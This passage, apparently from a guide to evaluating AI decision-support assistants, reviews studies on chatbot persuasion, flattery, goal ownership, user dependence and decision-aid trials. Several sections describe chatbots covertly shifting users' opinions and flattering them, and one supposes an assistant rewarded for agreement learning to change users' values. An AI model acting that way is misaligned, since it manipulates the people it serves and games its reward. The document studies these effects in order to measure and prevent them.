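| Written form | 52% |
| Version that leans towards staying | 46% |

The 20-point gap between the two leaning versions means that at least 20 people in every 100 would have chosen differently with the other version. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the true gap could be from 10 to 30 points. This gap shows how easily the assistant can move people, but not whether the ordinary version leans, so the evaluator also compares the ordinary version with the form. That difference is 8 points, which is small enough to be chance.

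Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, ran a test like this on a political question. They asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism has not gone far enough (0) or has gone too far (10). Most participants then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers instructed one version to hold the view that feminism hasn't gone far enough and another that it has gone too far, and they assigned no view to a third. They didn't tell any version to persuade people. A control group recorded their own opinions without AI.

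Compared with the control group, the "not far enough" version moved people 0.96 points towards its view and the "too far" version moved them 0.38 points towards its own, so final opinions in those two groups differed by about 1.3 points on an 11-point scale. The version with no assigned view also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". That put it almost midway between the other two, so without the control group it would have looked neutral.

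Participants found the three versions about equally persuasive, although their actual effects differed. The researchers used a language model to code the transcripts for flattery and found it in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the version. People whose conversations contained flattery felt more positive and thought the chatbot agreed with them more, but their opinions showed no sign of moving further.

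A reflection aid also collects a lot of information about its users, which may make it more persuasive. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), Rahman, Cowan and Desai had 240 people rank three shares that were about equally good investments, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The researchers had already assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for. When the AI tailored its arguments to the person's values and circumstances, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. The odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking were about twice as high with tailored arguments, although the recommendation and the evidence were the same.

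Tailoring made no detectable difference to how people rated the AI's quality, correctness or trustworthiness, or to whether they would use it again. But people reported feeling more influenced with tailoring. Evaluators should therefore ask about influence directly, without treating a "no" as proof that there was none. Frantzi and colleagues asked people how persuasive the chatbots were, and couldn't tell from the answers which one had influenced people most.

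Running this test on real decisions could do harm, since some people would take a job because of a leaning the evaluator created. Using imaginary offers would be safer, as would telling participants about the leaning well before they have to answer the employer. The evaluator should also check the transcripts to make sure the versions differed.

The test can also miss flattery, which pushes people further in whatever direction they already favour. Suppose half of the users start at 60 on a scale from 0 (certainly stay) to 100 (certainly move) and finish at 75, while the other half start at 40 and finish at 25. The average stays at 50. To catch this, the evaluator should compare how far people move from their starting points when they use the assistant with how far they move when they use the form.

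### When everyone moves the same way

Sometimes users move in the same direction because they have all learned something. Suppose 600 people have job offers from a company that is about to close the office where they would work, and none of them knows about the closure. The assistant tells its users, and most of them turn the offer down.

An evaluator can test this explanation by giving the same fact to people who don't use the assistant:

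| | Accept the job |
|---|---|
| Written form | 60% |
| Written form plus one sentence about the closure | 25% |
| Assistant | 20% |

The sentence alone produces 35 of the assistant's 40 points, so learning about the closure explains most of the shift. People who already knew about the closure provide another check. If the assistant moves them just as far, the news can't explain their shift.

True facts can also steer people if the assistant presents only those that favour one option. In the feminism experiment, the "not far enough" version introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations and responded to people's own reasons in 85%. The "too far" version introduced new evidence in 88% and responded to people's reasons in 52%. The first may have moved people further partly because it gave them more to think about, but both versions argued for one side. At the end of an opposite-leanings trial,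 the evaluator could give everyone the same balanced list of facts and ask for their preference again. If the gap between versions shrinks from 20 points to 5, users had mostly been missing different facts. If it stays at 20, the versions have probably changed how people weigh those facts.

A change in weights is harder to judge. Participants in the value-priorities experiment might have learned something about a stranger's job offer, but that wouldn't explain why they rated achievement as more important in their own lives. The shift also faded by the next task, whereas an insight would probably have lasted. Still, a shift towards personal values could be a correction if people neglect their own ambitions until someone asks about them. Ruth might need to hear that her own career counts too, while someone who already works every weekend might not.

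*DeliberationBench* (2026) tries to settle such cases with an outside comparison. The study randomly assigned people to discuss one of 12 policy topics with one of six AI models, or to a control condition. It then compared how their opinions changed with how opinions had changed in earlier deliberative polls, where people discussed the same proposals with one another. Ruth's decision can't be checked this way because no such poll exists for it.

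### Whether the preference feels like one's own

Even an assistant with no leaning can leave people with preferences that don't feel like theirs. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, tested what happens when AI puts people's goals into words. They asked 470 US adults to write at least 100 words about the past year. Half then wrote three goals for themselves. The others received three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and retyped them word for word so that both groups did some typing. Two weeks later, 332 people answered a follow-up survey:

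| | Wrote their own goals | Received goals from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the goals (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| "This goal reflects what I truly want" (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Had acted on two or more goals after two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

A language model scored the goals' quality on whether they were specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date. Human raters who checked 90 of the goals also preferred the AI's. An evaluator who looked only at the written goals would have concluded the AI had helped.

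Some of the gap in action may come from the goals themselves. People counted as having acted on a goal if they said they had taken at least one concrete step, which is easier with a vague goal. A walk counts as a step towards "get fitter", but not towards "swim 1 km every Tuesday until April". The other group also knew that a machine had written their goals, which may have lowered their ownership ratings.

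Chi and colleagues estimate that lower ownership explains about 32% of the effect on whether people acted at all. They measured ownership before anyone had a chance to act, so acting on a goal can't have affected it. But they didn't randomly assign ownership, so something else about the model's goals could have reduced both ownership and action. The loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with low confidence in their abilities than among people with high confidence. This is a concern for reflection aids because people who doubt their own judgment may be especially likely to seek help.

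Retyping finished goals is an extreme form of AI help. In the earlier trial by Schimpf and colleagues, an AI coach helped people develop their own career goals, and those people made more progress than people with no support. The danger is probably greatest for assistants that supply ready-made reasons, such as the one that tells Ruth she has outgrown her roots.

### Scales for ownership and autonomy

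The ownership scale has four statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One is "I feel a very high degree of personal ownership for these goals". Another is negative, that it is hard to think of the goals as one's own, so the evaluator subtracts its rating from 8. If Ruth rates the three positive statements 6, 6 and 5 and the negative one 3, her score is (6 + 6 + 5 + 5) ÷ 4, or 5.5. A separate slider, from 0 to 100, asks how far people feel they wrote the goals themselves. People who had written their own goals averaged 95, compared with 36 for people who had received them.

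A questionnaire should measure ownership separately from two related ideas, autonomous motivation and self-concordance. Autonomous motivation means acting from one's own will rather than under pressure. Self-concordance, which Schimpf and colleagues measured in their trial, means that a goal fits a person's lasting interests and values. Ruth might feel that the plan to move is her own while admitting that she is going partly because her manager keeps pushing her out. Or the assistant might propose a plan that fits her interests and values but still feels like someone else's.

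According to the theory that Chi and colleagues use, people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, putting effort into it and knowing it well. An assistant that steers people through its choice of questions reduces none of these. If it asks Ruth mostly about her career, she could score 7 for ownership and 100 for authorship, even though she might have made the opposite choice if it had asked about her family. So low ownership is a useful warning sign, but high ownership is no evidence against steering. The evaluation also needs the opposite-leanings test, because that test doesn't rely on people noticing the influence.

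### Making the next decision alone

To test for dependence, the evaluator can take the assistant away and give people another decision. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with arithmetic in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their first experiment, some participants had access to GPT-5 for 12 fraction problems and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

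Part of this gap may come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a panel of worked examples and removed it when they removed the AI, so that both groups lost something. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

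People who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main one. It still suggests that an assistant that asks Ruth questions would do less harm than one that tells her what to do.

For a reflection aid, the second decision might come a month after the first. Everyone could consider whether to rent a small flat near work or a larger one an hour away, with half an hour to think and without the chatbot or the written form. Coders would score their reasoning without knowing which aid each person had used. If the assistant had taught people to notice what they were leaving out, its users should do better than people who had used the form. If they do worse, or give up sooner, they may have become dependent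 on the assistant.

In the value-priorities experiment, people who had just talked to a chatbot spent about as long on the third dilemma as people who hadn't, so there was no sign that they had stopped making an effort. This is a little reassuring, but they had used the chatbot for only about ten minutes.

Someone may also be able to decide alone but unwilling to. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice were much less likely to leave a question unanswered, even though the advice was often wrong. When the researchers paid for correct answers, people asked for less advice and were more accurate. The researchers concluded that AI had affected people's willingness to use their own judgment more than their ability to do so.

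An evaluator can test whether people are willing to decide without the assistant by letting them choose between the assistant, the form and a blank page before the second decision, and asking them why. Ruth might reasonably pick the assistant because it reminded her to check the rent, but the evaluator should be concerned if she picks it because she no longer trusts herself to choose a flat, even if she would have chosen well without it.

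### Attachment and return visits

Trials of general chatbots have measured a more emotional kind of dependence. In the four-week UK trial that varied how warm an AI was, Kirk and colleagues also asked people how sad they felt when conversations ended. People who used the warmer versions scored 6.0 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who used the colder ones, and their wish for future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher. Across the trial, 23.0% of people wanted the AI more over time but liked it less, which the researchers consider a possible sign of dependence. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more person developed this pattern.

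The trial also tested behaviour by giving people the option to spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. In a parallel study where people had talked to it only once, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two studies. A single conversation had no detectable effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later. Attachment is therefore a bigger concern for a daily journaling app than for an assistant that Ruth uses once.

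Reflection aids deal with personal subjects, which raised reliance scores more than the AI's warmth did. People assigned to discuss their own lives scored 8.6 points higher for reliance than people who discussed politics, while warmer versions of the AI added only 2.7 points over colder ones. But the reliance score included acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. People have more chance to do either after a conversation about their job than after one about UK policy, and acting on good advice isn't a sign of dependence.

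In a second trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People assigned to personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, ended up slightly less emotionally dependent than people who could talk about anything. This differs from the UK result, possibly because the comparison group here could discuss personal matters too. Dependence was low to begin with, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

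Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished with higher dependence scores, even after adjusting for their earlier scores. But the study didn't randomly assign people to heavy or light use, and someone going through a bad month may both talk to a chatbot more and feel a greater need for it. Every group had a chatbot, so the study also can't show what would have happened without one. A trial could test whether longer use increases dependence by randomly assigning people different daily time limits.

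### When heavy use is sensible

Researchers usually judge whether people rely on AI too much by checking how often they accept its wrong answers. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) notes that far fewer studies cover questions with no known right answer. Ruth's decision is one of these questions. Counts of hours or visits are poor substitutes for a measure of overreliance.

The number of visits alone doesn't show whether someone depends on the assistant. Suppose Ruth opens it 12 times in the fortnight before her deadline and then not again until she is thinking of buying a flat. Another user also opens it 12 times in a fortnight, to ask whether to reply to a friend, what to have for lunch and whether she was right to be annoyed. Ruth is using the assistant much as she might use an accountant, while the other user may be relying on it for everyday judgements. The evaluator needs to know why people return,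 and whether they return less often for the same kind of problem as they get better at handling it. A company that earns money from frequent use has a reason to present every return visit as a success.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that scales for AI dependence often didn't match young adults' own accounts of it, particularly when a scale was based on time spent. The participants also tended to disagree with the statements in existing scales, such as one about feeling anxious or upset without access to a chatbot. Asking users what they would do if the assistant disappeared tomorrow may reveal more. A user who logs in often but says she would ring her sister and make a list instead probably isn't dependent on it.

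## Using experts and long deliberation as a reference standard

Evaluators would need fewer indirect measures if someone could tell them what Ruth ought to prefer. That person might be a careers expert, her sister, or Ruth herself if she had a month to think instead of an hour.

### Trained tasters and strawberry jam

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) scored people's preferences against expert opinion. They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked from very good to very bad. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while a control group wrote about why they had chosen their university subject.

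According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the control group's ratings correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who had analysed their reasons. This looks bad for reflection aids, since most of them ask people for reasons.

A second experiment, with 243 students choosing courses, gave similar results. Some students analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every feature of every course, much as Ruth would if she filled in a table of weights and ratings. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong features, and that rating every feature makes the options seem more alike.

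One weakness of the jam result is that most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have been relying on memory. In an early version, students who gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam agreed with the experts more, but there were only five of them. The students' ratings closely matched their written reasons, so an evaluator who measured only that match would have found nothing wrong.

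The larger objection is that a student who is happy with one brand hasn't made a mistake just because expert tasters prefer another. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept this objection in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, so they ran an experiment that used people's own later satisfaction as the standard.

Researchers asked 43 women to rate five posters, two of famous paintings and three humorous ones, and then let each woman take one home. Beforehand, about half had written down why they liked or disliked each poster. In the control group, 95% chose a painting, compared with 64% of those who had written down their reasons. About 25 days later, the researchers reached 40 of the women by phone. On a standardised scale of satisfaction with the poster, the control group averaged 0.26 and the other group −0.26.

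This is better evidence that analysing reasons can mislead people, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's taste. But the study was small, and the women were choosing something to look at, whose appeal is hard to put into words. Wilson and colleagues also expect the effect to be strongest when people know little about the subject. Ruth knows a lot about her family and her work, so listing reasons may distort her preferences less.

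### Facts for the experts, weights for Ruth

An expert's opinion about the best option includes a judgement about how much each consideration matters. The MIT Press Reader describes experiments in which people chose between imaginary cars, and the researchers had decided in advance which car was best. In some experiments, they gave the number of cupholders as much weight as fuel economy. When later researchers asked participants how much each feature mattered to them, they found that most had chosen the car their own ratings favoured, whether they had thought carefully, answered at once or been distracted.

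Medicine has the same problem with higher stakes. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that there is often no medically superior treatment. Doctors aren't especially good at guessing what their patients would choose. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' records matched their expressed wishes only 30.2% of the time.

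Experts are much more useful on facts and foreseeable consequences. An employment lawyer can tell Ruth whether her contract would let the company transfer her again, and an accountant can judge whether the company is likely to survive the year. An evaluator can ask these experts to write the answer key for a knowledge quiz or to check what the assistant told Ruth. Experts can also spot an option that is worse than another in every way she cares about.

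In the earlier table of weights and ratings, experts could therefore help fill in the ratings for pay, after allowing for rent and tax. But they have no special authority over the 50 points that Ruth gave to being near her family. If a careers adviser says she should go, the evaluator should ask which predictions the advice relies on and score only those.

People who have already made a similar move are another kind of expert. Unlike a lawyer, they know what the first winter in a new city is like. But people who stayed also have relevant knowledge, and both groups have had time to grow fond of what they chose, so an evaluator should consult both.

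### How well relatives know what someone wants

Ruth's sister may know better than any expert how much Ruth would miss home. Researchers have tested this kind of knowledge extensively, because relatives often have to make decisions for patients who can't speak for themselves. Researchers usually ask each patient what treatment they would want in an imagined emergency, and separately ask a relative to predict the patient's answers.

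*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies in which relatives or other representatives predicted patients' treatment preferences. Across 2,595 patient-representative pairs, the predictions were right about 68% of the time. Representatives whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin.

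Even 68% may overstate relatives' accuracy, because some questions are easy. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 pairs and four hypothetical strokes, found 76.5% agreement overall. Relatives were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would choose a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who guessed "yes" for everyone would have done slightly better. Patients were more divided on whether to join a certain type of clinical trial, and there relatives were right only about half the time, no better than chance.

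Shalowitz and colleagues tested a similar rule on a larger scale. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule used no information about the individual patient, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for relatives on the same questions. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used a computer model and survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict who would want resuscitation. The model was right up to 70.6% of the time, more often than the respondents' partners.

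Relatives often overestimate how well they know a person's wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared the answers of 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over with what their partners said they wanted at the end of life. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the proportion who were right ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. They also answered 11 questions, on a four-point scale, about what mattered to their partner. On average, they got 5.1 exactly right, and correctly judged whether something was important or not on 8.6. Ruth's sister might know that Ruth cares about her career without knowing how much.

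Relatives' own wishes also seem to affect their predictions. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Ruth's sister has an interest in the outcome because she would have to take over the hospital appointments.

It is unclear whether discussing a patient's wishes helps relatives predict them. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement when patients and relatives had done so. But the review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a study of 60 pairs in which relatives predicted better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher. If Ruth's sister read the transcript of Ruth's session, she might understand Ruth better, but she might also pick up any slant the assistant had introduced.

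All these studies treat the patient's own answer as correct and score the relative's answer against it. Ruth can still speak for herself, so her sister's disagreement can't show that Ruth is wrong. But it can give the evaluator a reason to ask more questions, for example if her sister says, "She has never once mentioned money to me."

### What a fully informed Ruth would want

Perhaps the best judge is an improved version of Ruth. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. She wants the marriage only because she doesn't know this, so getting it wouldn't be good for her.

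Full-information accounts of a person's good try to correct for such ignorance. Norlin (1995) summarises them as saying that what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, both intellectually and imaginatively, her situation and the ways her life might go. In Peter Railton's version, it is what this fully informed person would want her actual, less informed self to want. The difference matters because a fully informed Ruth would have no use for a trial month in the new city, but she might well want the actual Ruth to have one.

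The philosopher David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this approach is unworkable. One difficulty is that no single point of view may be able to take in every possible life. Never having lived anywhere else is part of what it is like to stay in one's home town for ever and never wonder about other places. An idealised Ruth who remembers ten years in another city can't know that home-town life from the inside, but if she has to forget each life before trying the next, she can't compare them.

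Connie Rosati raised a second objection in the 1995 paper that Norlin reviews. She holds that something can be good for a person only if it connects with what that person cares about. Complete information might change Ruth so much that her idealised self cared about different things, and it isn't obvious why the actual Ruth should take that self's advice. Ruth might also have ideals that conflict with her present motives. If she is ambitious but wishes she weren't, a better-informed version of her with the same ambition might only tell her how to get promoted. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among her motives, so the informed self would take them into account. This helps with ideals Ruth already has, but it doesn't explain why she should defer to a self that the information has changed.

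Defenders can accept some of this. If some well-informed versions of Ruth would recommend moving and others would recommend staying, perhaps neither life is better for her. Nobody can know everything, but the woman with the sweetheart would still have been better off knowing that the two of them were incompatible. So a less ambitious standard is still possible, namely what people prefer after much more thought and information than a short session allows.

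### The long-deliberation benchmark

An evaluator can create this standard by randomly assigning some participants to deliberate for much longer than the rest. For example, 900 people with job offers and at least a month to reply could be divided at random into three equal groups. One group fills in the written form, one uses the assistant for an hour, and one deliberates for three weeks. Everyone states a preference on the same day at the end of the month, so that all three groups have had the same amount of time to receive news.

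The long process should use several methods, because the jam and poster experiments suggest that listing reasons can distort preferences. Ruth might meet a careers adviser, talk to one person who moved and one who stayed, get the same checked facts from an accountant and a lawyer, and spend a weekend in the new city without explaining how she feels. Several teams of facilitators should run the process independently, and people should be assigned to them at random. The facilitators should not use the assistant under test or know what its users tend to choose.

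The evaluator then compares the groups' final preferences:

| | Accept | Decline | Pursue a third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written form | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Assistant | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Long deliberation | 45% | 35% | 20% |

A simple measure of the distance between two groups adds up the differences in each column, ignoring their signs, and halves the total:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

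Here *p* and *q* are the two groups' percentages for option *i*. The written-form group is (15 + 0 + 15) ÷ 2 = 15 points from the long-deliberation group. The assistant group is (7 + 1 + 6) ÷ 2 = 7 points from it, about half as far, mainly because more of the assistant's users thought of a third option, such as asking their present employer for a raise.

Two groups of 300 people with identical underlying preferences would typically be about 4.5 points apart by chance. The evaluator can check this by repeatedly shuffling people between the groups at random and recalculating *D*.

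The evaluator should also compare people who started with similar values, because the overall percentages can match even if the wrong people chose each option. An assistant that ignored its users and assigned options at random in the proportions 45, 35 and 20 would match the long deliberation's percentages. Suppose that after long deliberation 25% of people who initially put family first accept their offers, as do 65% of those who put their careers first. If the groups are equal in size, the average is 45%. An assistant that led 45% of each group to accept would match that average but be off by 20 percentage points in each group.

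The evaluator can also send some of the assistant's users and some of the form's users through the long process afterwards. If the assistant achieves much of what long deliberation does, fewer of its users than the form's users should change their minds. However, an assistant that made people stubborn would produce the same result, so the evaluator should also compare the two groups' final decisions. If 45% of the form's users accept after long deliberation but 58% of the assistant's users do, the assistant has probably had an influence that three weeks of further thought didn't remove.

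The benchmark needs testing too. If people who deliberated for three weeks are less satisfied with their choices a year later than people who used the form, as happened with the posters, there is little reason for an assistant to imitate the long process. People may also drop out of a process this long.

### When long deliberations disagree

People who deliberate at length will still choose differently from one another, as they should if their families and values differ. Differences between the teams' results are more troubling, because random assignment gives each team a similar mix of people. Suppose three teams each work with 100 people, and the shares who accept their offers are 35%, 45% and 55%. Chance would not usually produce a gap as large as 20 points, so some of what people concluded depended on who helped them.

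The teams may have passed on different facts, which the evaluator can check with a balanced list, as in the opposite-leanings test. If the gap remains, the 45% average depends partly on which teams the evaluator hired, and reporting the range would be more honest. The range includes the assistant's 52% but not the form's 60%. This is modest evidence in the assistant's favour, but the evaluator could not conclude that 52% was too high.

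To learn what the disagreement means for individuals, the evaluator can ask some people to work with a second team and others to return to their first team for the same number of meetings. If many more people change their preference with a new team, their preferences depend on which team they work with. For some people, the two options may be so closely matched, or so different in kind, that thinking longer won't produce one answer. The evaluator should worry if nearly all of these people are certain after using the assistant.

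Agreement between teams is reassuring only if the teams differ. Three groups of advisers who trained together and all moved away from home for their careers might agree because they share assumptions.

### Training an assistant to match a panel

A developer may want to train an assistant on the benchmark. Suppose a company asks 20 careers advisers which option each user should choose, then rewards the assistant whenever a user agrees with them, and agreement rises from 55% to 80%. If the advisers value careers more than most users do, the assistant will have learned to change what users value, though the company could announce that its users now decide like experts. This can happen without anyone telling the assistant to do it, because pushing users towards the advisers' answer earns the same reward as helping them reason.

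Training on the results of long deliberation carries a similar risk. The assistant might learn that people of Ruth's age and salary usually decline, and guide her towards declining. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) makes a related criticism of AI tools meant to predict an unconscious patient's wishes from their digital records. If the records contain no relevant evidence, the tool can still produce a plausible answer, but at best that answer reflects what similar people want.

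*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) uses a test design that could help expose imposed values. The study gave four language models medical cases with different statements of what the patient cared about, such as quality of life over length of life. There were 13 versions, one with no stated preferences and two for each of six values, with opposing statements. The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5, and reported whether the patient's values had influenced it.

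To test a reflection aid, the evaluator could give three simulated users the same job offer. One would say that family comes before career, one would say the reverse, and one would state no values. Coders would then compare the assistant's questions and summaries. If it asks the first two users mainly about promotion, its emphasis doesn't come from their stated values. Its responses to the third user would show which way it leans by default. The evaluator should judge from these comparisons and give little weight to the assistant's own report that it took the user's values into account.

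Developers can reduce the risk by using panels to check facts and point out considerations the assistant missed, without rewarding the assistant based on which option a user chooses. If they do train on a long-deliberation benchmark, the evaluator needs a new benchmark, with participants and facilitators the developer has never used. Otherwise, a high score may show only that the assistant has learned the last group's conclusions.

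## What trials of patient decision aids improved, and how large a trial must be

Few evaluators will be able to pay for weeks of deliberation with hundreds of people. Most will rely on questionnaires, and trials of patient decision aids give the best idea of how much an aid can change each score. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), a Cochrane review of medical evidence, combined results from 209 randomised trials with a total of 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions, including ones about heart drugs, cancer screening and joint replacement.

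### What changed and what didn't

| Measure | With a decision aid, compared with usual care | 95% confidence interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0–100) | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 |
| Informed choice that fits the person's values | 1.75 times as many people | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 |
| Feeling uninformed (0–100) | 10.0 points lower | 7.7 to 12.3 lower | 58 |
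| Feeling unclear about values (0–100) | 7.9 points lower | 6.0 to 9.7 lower | 55 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 |
| Regret (0–100) | 1.2 points lower | 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher | 22 |

Stacey and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate-certainty for informed choices that fit people's values and high-certainty for every other row. The gain in knowledge equals a little more than one extra correct answer on a ten-question quiz.

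The figure of 1.75 is a risk ratio, which here is the share of people with an aid who make an informed choice that fits their values, divided by the same share among people with usual care. If the share with usual care is 30%, a ratio of 1.75 means that the share with an aid is 52.5%. The ratio can't apply to every decision, because a starting share of 60% would become 105%. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* describes a study in which 92.7% of the comparison group and 94.2% of the aid group chose in line with their values. If everyone in the aid group had done so, the ratio would still have been only 1.08.

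Better knowledge may account for much of the 1.75, because an index like the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice also requires people to pass a knowledge test. Suppose 95% of choices fit people's attitudes with or without an aid, and the aid raises the share who pass the test from 32% to 55%. If passing is unrelated to fit, the share who both pass and make a choice that fits rises from 30% to 52%, even though the share of choices that fit stays at 95%. In the trials of values exercises that Witteman and colleagues combined, which counted mismatches separately from knowledge, the improvement was only 4 percentage points.

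### Why regret hardly moved

Patient decision aids had the largest effect on scores closely related to their content. The aids present facts and risks, and people who used them knew more facts and felt better informed. Regret, which depends on what happens in the months after the decision, barely changed.

We would expect this if aids help, because people who would have chosen the same treatment anyway dilute the effect, as they do with wellbeing. If an aid led 10 in every 100 people to a better choice, and each of them felt 12 points less regret, average regret would fall by 1.2 points, which is the pooled result.

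We would also expect knowledge scores to rise and regret to stay the same if the regret scale is too insensitive to register a benefit, since many patients score at or near zero without any aid. We would expect the same result if aids taught patients to answer the knowledge test without helping them make better decisions.

The pooled averages can't show which explanation is right. An evaluator of Ruth's assistant could include quiz questions on relevant facts that the assistant never mentioned, such as the new employer's pension terms. If its users do better on those too, the assistant probably prompted them to find things out for themselves.

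A more direct test would check whether people later got what they had said they wanted, such as less pain or, in Ruth's case, regular evenings with her family. *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* (Jordan, 2024) notes that no trial in the review measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences in this way.

The comparison with usual care also makes the aids look better, because usual care could mean general information, a leaflet about another topic or nothing at all. The advantage can disappear when the comparison group gets better support. In *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction* (2025), the average score for feeling uninformed was 18 among women with the aid and 19 among women with good standard care. Two earlier trials on the same decision, in which the comparison group received a leaflet,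 also found no clear difference in decisional conflict.

The published reports of 161 of the 209 trials gave too little detail to judge blinding. People who know they have received the new aid may say they feel better informed just to be polite, but this wouldn't raise their scores on a quiz. Only a tenth of the trials contributed to the result on informed choices that fit people's values, so Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a plain-language summary, reports only moderate confidence in that result.

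### Trials of AI-based aids

The review's searches ended in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. No comparable pooled result exists for AI. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) cites a review of 39 publications on AI in care planning that were too varied to combine. The randomised trials published in 2025 and 2026 are mostly small, and several didn't test a chatbot.

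*Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results. All 201 patients received educational material about treatments for knee osteoarthritis. Half also answered questions about their preferences and saw a personal forecast of how a knee replacement would go, made by a model trained on more than 700,000 operations. Treatment matched the stated choice for 91% of patients with the full aid and 76% without it. Regret was similar in the two groups at three months, but at six to nine months it averaged 18.2 with the full aid and 27.2 without it, a far larger gap than in the Cochrane review.

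Healthier knees may explain the lower regret more than better decisions do. Knee health was also similar at three months, but by six to nine months it averaged 69.5 out of 100 with the aid and 47.0 without. Better choices about surgery can't explain a gap that large. About 25% of the aid group and 15% of the others had a knee replacement, so even if every extra operation had raised a patient's score from 0 to 100, the average would have risen by only 10 points. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the aid made patients more engaged and more likely to stick to their treatment. But patients rated their own knees and knew which group they were in, and one of the two surgeons had helped to develop the aid.

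Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to advice in *Web-Based Personalized Machine Learning Recommendations to Enhance Shared Decision-Making*. They analysed data from 367 men in Taiwan who were deciding whether to have a blood test for prostate cancer. All the men watched a video, had counselling and rated what mattered to them. Half then saw a message that began "Your most likely choice is", based on a model of what similar men had chosen.

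The message lowered decisional conflict by 3.77 points on a 64-point scale (*d* = −0.44), or about 6 points out of 100. But the groups didn't differ reliably on the six statements about knowing the options and being clear about one's values. The improvement came mainly from men feeling that they had enough advice, were sure and had found the decision easy. A reflection aid that produced this pattern would make its users more certain without making them feel better informed or clearer about what they wanted.

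Lin and colleagues also conclude that the message strongly influenced what men chose. Among men whose message predicted that they would accept the test, 50.7% accepted, compared with 24.2% of the control group. However, the model based its predictions on each man's own answers, so these men were already likelier to accept. Among all the men who saw a message, 29.7% accepted, and the difference from the control group could be due to chance. The message could still have pushed some men towards the test and others away from it. To find out, the researchers could have calculated a prediction for each man in the control group without showing it to him, then compared men in the two groups who had the same prediction.

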